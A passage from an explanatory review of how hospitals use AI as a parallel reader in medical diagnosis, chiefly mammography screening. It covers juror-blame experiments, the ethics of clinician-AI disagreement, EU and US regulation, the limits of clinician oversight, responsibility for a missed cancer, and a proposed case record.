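The German physicians were more lenient overall than the American adults, by 0.67 points. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians, too, gave weight to both the AI's advice and standard care. The evidence for this is thin, because the effect of accepting the advice did not differ significantly by type of advice (P = 0.23). The ratings fit about as well with the simpler rule that accepting the AI's advice is more reasonable whatever the advice is. The physicians also worked at four academic hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice cases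 than court-appointed experts.

Many participants failed comprehension or attention checks or did not finish. The 2020 analysis excluded about a third of those who completed the study, and the later one excluded 43% of those who took part. Tobia and colleagues found similar results when they included everyone.

Every treatment in the design caused harm, so doctors who accepted the AI's advice had followed bad advice, and Tobia and colleagues describe those who rejected it as having rejected correct advice. Participants in 2020 were more forgiving of doctors who erred by following the AI than of those who erred by rejecting its advice. The radiology studies had similar results. None of the experiments could include the many doctors who correctly overrule an AI, because their patients have no reason to sue.

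### What this could mean for parallel review

None of these experiments included a separate arbitrator, so the effect of parallel review on blame has to be inferred.

Suppose a first reader clears a woman's mammogram, the AI flags it, an arbitrator dismisses the flag, and the woman is diagnosed with cancer a year later. The first reader gave an opinion without knowing the AI's, as the radiologist did at the start of the double-read version, but the arbitrator rejected a correct warning. The London arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' experiment recorded only their final decisions, so they would look rather like the single-read radiologist. Arbitrators who recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's would look more like the double-read radiologist, which might protect them.

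But the record that protects the first reader may expose the arbitrator to blame, because it could show a jury a box around the tumour and the arbitrator's decision to dismiss it. The jury would not see the cases in which arbitrators were right to dismiss the AI's flags, which in the London experiment outnumbered the wrongly dismissed cancers by about 25 to 1. The NEJM AI results suggest that such figures can change jurors' minds. A service should therefore record how often its AI's flags are false at the threshold it uses, since the false discovery rate from the manufacturer's test set could be very different.

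When the radiologist and the AI both miss an abnormality, the record shows that they agreed. In the NEJM AI study, participants blamed the radiologist about as much when the AI had also missed the abnormality as when there was no AI. In the brain bleed case, they blamed the radiologist much less if they knew that the AI rarely missed anything. A patient whose cancer was missed by both might therefore find it harder to win a case than one whose cancer was missed only by the radiologist, even though the harm is the same.

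### What the vignettes leave out

The percentages in these studies reflect individual answers, but real jurors deliberate. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from each group in the Nature Health study, a majority of jurors would initially side with the patient in about 94% of juries in the single-read case and 47% in the double-read case. Deliberation could widen or narrow that gap, and many courts require more than a bare majority.

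Jurors would also hear expert witnesses. Tobia and colleagues point out that one side would probably call an expert who favoured taking the AI's advice and the other an expert who opposed it. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, one of the researchers, calls the experiment just one piece of a complex picture. Participants in the cross-national study were told to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, but the parties in a real case may dispute causation.

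The vignettes asked only about the doctor. In a real case the patient might also sue the hospital that chose the system or the manufacturer that built it, and jurors who can blame someone else may judge the doctor differently. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that people held hospitals more responsible, and were more inclined to complain or take legal action, when AI was involved in an adverse event than when a physician had worked alone. These reactions were weaker when the physician had collaborated interactively with the AI. Parallel review limits such interaction during the first reading, and it is unclear whether the public would count later arbitration as collaboration.

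None of these studies compared its results with real verdicts. Their results may still matter outside court, because lawyers negotiate settlements based partly on what they expect a jury to decide.

### Less blame is not the same as safer care

In the Nature Health study, the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. Reading the scan first reduced the radiologist's blame for the mistake, but the study did not measure whether doing so makes such mistakes less common. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says this question needs more research and hospitals must weigh the lower legal risk against the extra reading time. The experiments on reading order described earlier found little difference in overall accuracy.

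Fear of blame can also make care worse. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, warns in Penn State's account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then suffer anxiety and discomfort from unnecessary tests. In the London experiment, the recall rate would have more than doubled if arbitrators had accepted every flag to protect themselves.

Reducing clinicians' responsibility may not help either. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 licensed physicians diagnose ten written cases, first alone and then with advice from GPT-5.2. They randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24 and gave each group a different statement about who was responsible for the diagnosis.

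| Responsibility | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---:|
| Control group | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Physicians who shared responsibility were less accurate, which could be due to chance (P = 0.07), but their confidence was also a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Physicians who were made fully responsible did no better than the control group. Reminders at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), perhaps because they prompted physicians to check the case again when a mistake was most likely. The physicians knew which arrangement they had been given, and no real patient depended on their answers. Liu and Wu acknowledge that such reminders might lose their effect with repetition, and a screening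 arbitrator would see far more than ten disagreements, most of them false alarms.

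## Ethics, law and guidance: who answers for the final decision

A hospital that uses parallel review has to decide who settles a disagreement between a clinician and an AI, and who answers to the patient if the final decision is wrong. Ethicists have approached these questions by comparing the AI to a colleague who gives a second opinion. Philosophers call it peer disagreement when two equally competent people examine the same evidence and reach different conclusions. One common view is that each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, and so become less confident in their own conclusion.

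### Why an AI is not quite a colleague

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, discuss a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't find out how the algorithm reached its answer, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, quote Grote and Berens's view that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because it probably learned from several experts. *Trade-offs in algorithmic clinical decision making* (2020), a blog post on Grote and Berens's paper, lists blurred accountability and risks to patients' health among the drawbacks of deferring.

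Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, begin with what makes a human second opinion useful. Their argument has four premises:

- A second opinion comes from a qualified equal who has examined the case as carefully as the first doctor, so the doctor in charge may not dismiss it without a justification.
- Two doctors can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons. One may point out something the other overlooked, or they may agree that they need another test.
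- An AI cannot take part in this exchange, because it neither gives reasons of the kind a doctor gives nor responds to the doctor's.
- An AI cannot bear responsibility for a mistake.

The doctor in charge must therefore either accept an AI diagnosis they cannot confirm or dismiss evidence without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another physician must give an opinion if the AI contradicts the doctor's initial diagnosis. If the AI agrees, no further step is needed. This is the tie-break rule from the section on mathematics, but they defend it on grounds of responsibility.

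They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis, then dies before the two can discuss it. In their view, the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. This seems right, but it isn't enough to establish their conclusion. A sensible doctor would still look at the scan again and might well change the diagnosis, but couldn't defend the new one by saying only that the colleague was usually right.

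One response is to have the AI explain its output. Techniques such as LIME estimate which features of a case most influenced that output. Kempt and Nagel object that the doctor still has to interpret these features, and will do so with the same assumptions that led to the first diagnosis. They also reject letting the doctor adjust the AI's settings during a disagreement, since the doctor could keep adjusting them until the AI's output matched the doctor's diagnosis.

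Another reply is that the AI's accuracy should be enough. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective, and societies have rules for compensating people the drugs harm. Kempt and Nagel respond that a good record is a reason to trust the AI in general but not a reason for a particular diagnosis, so siding with the AI because of its record would end the disagreement without resolving it.

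This response is less convincing for patients, who mostly want the right diagnosis, because adding a second human to a sufficiently good AI can lower accuracy. The lack of reasons also matters less in imaging. An AI that marks a spot on a mammogram gives the arbitrator something to examine, even without an explanation of why the spot looks suspicious. The argument is stronger for a diagnosis that depends on weighing a patient's history, symptoms and test results, where an answer without reasons gives a colleague little to check.

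Clinicians disagree about how to regard the AI. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting melanoma, some compared a second opinion from AI to one from a more expert colleague, and others to one from a peer or someone less expert. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes an ideal in which clinicians and algorithms divide the work in whatever way produces the best results for patients, including fairness between groups. If that is the aim, it matters little whether the AI counts as a peer, and a hospital should choose its rule for resolving disagreements by testing which one works best.

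The premise about responsibility is harder to dispute. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. AI does none of these, so a clinician's accountability can't pass to it. Some person or organisation therefore has to answer for the decision, but the argument doesn't settle which one.

Kempt and Nagel's rule also depends on the doctor judging first. They recognise that doctors may be tempted to look at the AI's diagnosis and then make their own match it. They suggest two remedies in a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021): software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis, and an appeal to professional ethics. The software is the better safeguard, since even trained physicians in the experiments described earlier followed wrong suggestions.

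### Agreement also needs a justification

Kempt and Nagel write that a doctor whose diagnosis a second opinion confirms has no reason to suspect a mistake. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can find this out only by comparing reasons, which nobody can do with an opaque AI. So if the rule requires a second doctor because the AI can't explain its disagreement, it should also require one when the AI agrees. The AI would then add work instead of saving it, which Jongsma and Sand consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

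Agreement between a human and an AI can mislead, since both often missed the same cancers in the archived screening studies. But that doesn't mean a second doctor must review every agreed case. Even though the AI can't explain its reading of an individual case, a hospital can justify relying on agreement if it measures how often agreed cases turn out to be wrong and finds that rate low enough to accept.

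A first reader who clears a mammogram cannot know how often the AI misses the same cancers that readers miss. The hospital can find out, and it decided to accept results without further review when the reader and the AI agree. It should therefore have to justify that decision and answer for it, whether or not the reader was careless.

### Disagreements that another opinion may not settle

Pozzi and colleagues doubt that any single rule can deal with every disagreement. They describe a 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in the lung. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut before. An imaginary AI, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment, partly because the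 patient is stable and worried about bleeding.

Calling in another doctor takes time, and the patient might need treatment quickly. The new doctor might also suggest a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, leaving Dr Parker with three opinions instead of two. Dr Parker could instead reconsider because of the AI's recommendation, without following it, and choose a short course of blood thinners.

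Pozzi and colleagues think clinicians should first ask what the disagreement is about. PE-TER may lack evidence that Dr Parker has, such as how the patient looks and what the patient fears. PE-TER and Dr Parker may also have the same evidence but weigh it differently. Or the disagreement may be about values, since PE-TER's advice reduces the risk from the clot and Dr Parker's reduces the risk of bleeding. Another doctor may be little help with a question of values, which the patient may be better able to answer.

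They conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements is undesirable. This is persuasive for treatment decisions like Dr Parker's, but less so for screening, where the question is usually whether to recall someone and there is time for a colleague to review the case. A fixed rule also prevents clinicians from choosing which of their disagreements a colleague will see.

A hospital could combine the two approaches by setting rules for which disagreements go to an arbitrator, while letting the arbitrator do more than pick a side. The arbitrator might order another test, ask the patient a question or choose a treatment that neither side had proposed. Urgent cases would need an exception so that treatment could start before the arbitrator replied.

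### What European and American law require

The European Union's AI Act classes much diagnostic software as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output", in the wording that Pozzi and colleagues quote. Article 26(2) requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

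A clinician can do all this after seeing the AI's answer. Article 14 does not require the clinician to read the case independently first, or a colleague to arbitrate when the clinician and the AI disagree. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "structured override protocols" to reduce automation bias. A hospital could write arbitration into such a protocol, but the guide presents the protocols as best practice, not a legal duty.

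The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. This rule is designed to prevent false matches, since one doubtful person can stop any action. It would work badly in cancer screening. In the worked example from the section on mathematics, a service that flagged a person only if the AI and two humans agreed would raise about 2 false alarms among 9,900 healthy people, but detect only 54 of the 100 people with the disease.

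The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Medical devices belong to the second group, so the later date should apply to most diagnostic AI.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes current FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". Independent review here means checking the grounds for a recommendation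 the software has already made, and the clinician doesn't have to reach a diagnosis first.

The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so an AI that reads mammograms is still a device that needs the FDA's permission. The agency can specify the order of reading when it approves a product. In 1998, it approved ImageChecker for use after an unaided reading. That condition applied to one product, and the FDA's decision-support guidance contains no general requirement for an independent reading or arbitration.

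Clinicians' duty to get a second reading, where it exists, comes from screening rules. Kempt and Nagel describe the second opinion in German breast screening as a legal requirement, and the English guidance requires two readers for every mammogram. A service that wants to replace one reader with AI therefore has to satisfy both its screening authority and the software regulator.

| Rule | Status | Must a human judge the case before seeing the AI's answer? | Must someone arbitrate disagreements? |
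|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, human oversight | EU law; should apply to most diagnostic AI from August 2028 | No | No |
| AI Act, two-person check | EU law for remote biometric identification only | No; two people verify the AI's match | No; nobody may act unless both confirm |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Non-binding US guidance | No; clinicians must be able to review the basis for the advice | No |
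| English breast screening guidance | National guidance for services | Not specifically; it requires two readers and lets services choose whether to blind the second | Yes, but each service chooses which cases |
| Rule of disagreement | Ethicists' proposal | Yes | Yes, by another physician |

Other guidance is mostly about the power to overrule AI. Pozzi and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's call for clinicians to be able to override AI decisions, and the American Medical Association's recommendation that qualified people have specified points at which to intervene. They object that such guidance leaves clinicians to decide for themselves when overruling the AI is justified.

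In negligence cases, courts judge a decision after harm has occurred. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that an AI's better average accuracy cannot by itself create a duty to use it. It proposes that doctors' duties should depend partly on whether their institution has endorsed the system and whether it meets minimum standards of transparency. It also considers procedures for settling conflicts between doctors and AI. If courts took this approach, an arbitrator who followed a hospital's written procedure and recorded a sound reason would presumably be easier to defend than one who ignored a flag.

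### Can clinicians provide the oversight?

Rules that rely on a clinician's power to overrule AI assume that the clinician can tell when to use it. In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is fragile. In their example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrules it, they must document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient, and they may be liable if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that responsibility for safety is shifting from developers to doctors who already have too little time.

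In the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call human oversight more symbolic reassurance than real protection. One reason they give is that a single reviewer is poorly placed to notice harms to particular groups of patients. For example, an endocrinologist who sees a few flagged nodules a week could not discover that a tool raises more false alarms for one ethnic group than another.

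In a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose four conditions for better oversight, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. They say hospitals should provide for these from the purchase of a system until its retirement, instead of relying on each clinician's vigilance. The proposal overlaps with Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires competence, training and authority. The article does not mention time, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues say clinicians lack.

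Under parallel review, these conditions apply mainly to the arbitrator, because the first reader doesn't see the AI's output and so can't oversee it. Arbitrators in the London experiment had the authority to overrule the AI, but they had only brief training with it and didn't see its scores. They could also intervene only in the cases that reached them. When the first reader and the AI agree, no clinician oversees the AI's judgement on that patient.

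The Regulatory Review summarises a more radical argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that most clinicians have neither the expertise nor the time to evaluate medical AI. He cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray would be unlikely to discover this, but testing the algorithm at several hospitals would reveal it quickly.

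In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles in oversight, with training and support. In the long term, he wants some AI systems to work without constant checking by clinicians. Developers would have to show that a system performs well with minimal oversight, and experts would then audit random samples of its work. He expects this to help most in places with few specialists, since hospitals with the least money also have the least time for careful checking.

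The evidence gives Price some support. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can do better on complex reasoning tasks than people with access to the same AI, but acknowledges that such tests don't reflect the full range of medical practice. The tie-break rule also did worse than the AI alone in Berger and colleagues' datasets.

However, random audits find rare errors slowly, so audits in breast screening would need to concentrate on riskier cases. Price's plan also requires evidence that most systems don't yet have. GEMINI, MASAI and PRAIM all kept people in the process, and none tested what happens when an AI clears or recalls patients alone.

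He disagrees with Kempt and Nagel less than it seems, because they limit their rule to places where doctors are available and accept that where there are none, the need for care outweighs their concerns about responsibility. Someone must still answer for mistakes there, and if no clinician reviews the case, only the organisations that developed, approved, bought and monitored the system can do so.

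### One missed cancer under three designs

Suppose a woman's mammogram shows a small distortion in her left breast. The first reader takes it for normal tissue. The AI marks it, with a score just above the threshold, but the service decides not to recall her. Fourteen months later, doctors find a cancer in the same place.

*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes two conditions that many philosophers set for moral responsibility. The person must have controlled the decision and understood enough about it and its likely consequences. Ignorance is no excuse if it results from negligence. The table applies these conditions to three designs. In the third, the AI drafts a report that mentions the distortion, and the clinician deletes that sentence before approving the report.

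| | AI as second reader | AI as additional reader | Approval of an AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | Knew only the images; could have recalled her | Knew the images and that a colleague would also read them; could have recommended recall | Knew the AI's opinion from the start; could have kept the sentence or asked a colleague |
| Arbitrator | Knew that the AI and the first reader disagreed; could have recalled her | Knew that the human readers had cleared her and the AI had not; could have recalled her | No arbitrator |
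| Hospital | Knew that one person would read most images; could have changed the threshold or given arbitrators more time and training | Knew how often its panel dismissed flags; could have followed up those women | Knew that one person could delete a warning; could have required an unaided reading and sent disagreements to a colleague |
| Manufacturer | Knew which cancers the AI found poorly in tests; could have told the hospital | The same | The same, and could have made the software keep deleted warnings |

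When the AI is the second reader, the first reader answers for misjudging the distortion but not for ignoring the AI's warning, which they never saw. The arbitrator had more information and the final say, but most of the flags that arbitrators dismiss are false alarms, so dismissing this one wasn't in itself negligent. A fair judgement would depend on whether the arbitrator examined the marked spot, compared it with earlier images and had a sound reason for dismissing the flag.

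If the AI is an additional reader, the woman has had at least three human opinions, and more people share the responsibility. The panel may also find it harder to recall her, because that means agreeing with software over colleagues. The hospital can reduce this pressure by choosing panel members who didn't read the case the first time.

When a clinician approves a draft, one person makes the decision. If the clinician deleted a warning from the draft, the case against them looks strong, because they knew of the warning and had full control. But the hospital chose a process in which nobody else would learn of the deletion.

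The hospital and the manufacturer also depend on each other for information. If a manufacturer advised recalibrating the AI, as the manufacturer did in GEMINI, and a hospital ignored the advice in routine care, the hospital would be responsible for the result. If the hospital replaced its mammography machines without telling the manufacturer, the manufacturer could hardly warn it that the AI's scores might change.

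Now suppose the AI's score was just below the threshold, so the AI missed the cancer too. There is then no arbitrator to hold responsible under any of the three designs.

With the AI as second reader, only one person has looked at the images, instead of the two who would have before the hospital introduced AI. The hospital has to justify that change, and could do so with evidence that the new arrangement finds at least as many cancers overall. With the AI as an additional reader, the woman has still had two human readings, so the AI's miss did not leave her worse off than before. Under draft approval, the clinician read a draft report that described the images as normal, which may have made the cancer harder to notice, as seems to have happened in the eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes. A hospital that knows about this effect and still uses drafts shares responsibility for the miss.

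The law is less clear. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Aldhafeeri, 2025), a review of 38 papers, lists liability as unresolved when radiologists rely on an FDA-cleared tool that misses an abnormality. The allocation of blame above is therefore a moral one, and a court could decide differently.

### A record of each case

Nobody can apply these distinctions years later unless the hospital has kept the relevant facts. The next table shows what a record of the woman's case could contain if the AI had been the second reader and flagged her.

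| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's judgement | No recall, 09:14; AI result hidden | Whether the reader judged independently |
| AI's judgement | Recall, 09:02; box in left breast; score 0.71 | Whether the AI marked the cancer or something else |
| Software and operating point | Version 4.2; threshold 0.68 | Whether an update or a different threshold would have changed the result |
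| What the arbitrator saw | Current and previous mammograms, AI's box, first reader's opinion; no score | What the arbitrator could have known |
| Arbitrator's decision and reason | No recall, 15:40; unchanged since previous mammogram | Whether the arbitrator had a sound reason |
| Later outcome | Cancer in the marked place after 14 months | Which judgements were right |

The hospital should also record who made each human judgement and lock the entries so that nobody can alter them after learning the outcome. Corrections can go in as new entries. If the AI is a language model, the record should include the exact input it received, in case that contained the clinician's diagnosis.

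The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* describes these logging rules as a way to verify an AI's outputs afterwards. Six months is far too short for breast screening in England, where three years pass between invitations. The Act also requires logs of remote biometric identification to identify the people who verified each match, but it has no equivalent rule for medical arbitrators.

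The complete record in the table is a proposal. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's decision-support guidance requires it, and the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations do not fill that gap. Baek and colleagues advise keeping first answers and revisions, but these are only some of the table's entries.

The record need not take clinicians much time to complete. Software can fill in everything except the human judgements, the reason, and the later outcome. The arbitrator can choose the reason from a short list, since a few reasons accounted for most of the GEMINI panel's dismissals.

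Arbitrators should have to give a reason both when they accept the AI's flag and when they reject it. In Toro-Tobon and colleagues' thyroid example, the specialist has to justify overruling the AI but not following it. If arbitrators had to record reasons only when they dismissed a flag, the same imbalance would arise, and those short of time might recall healthy women to avoid the extra work.
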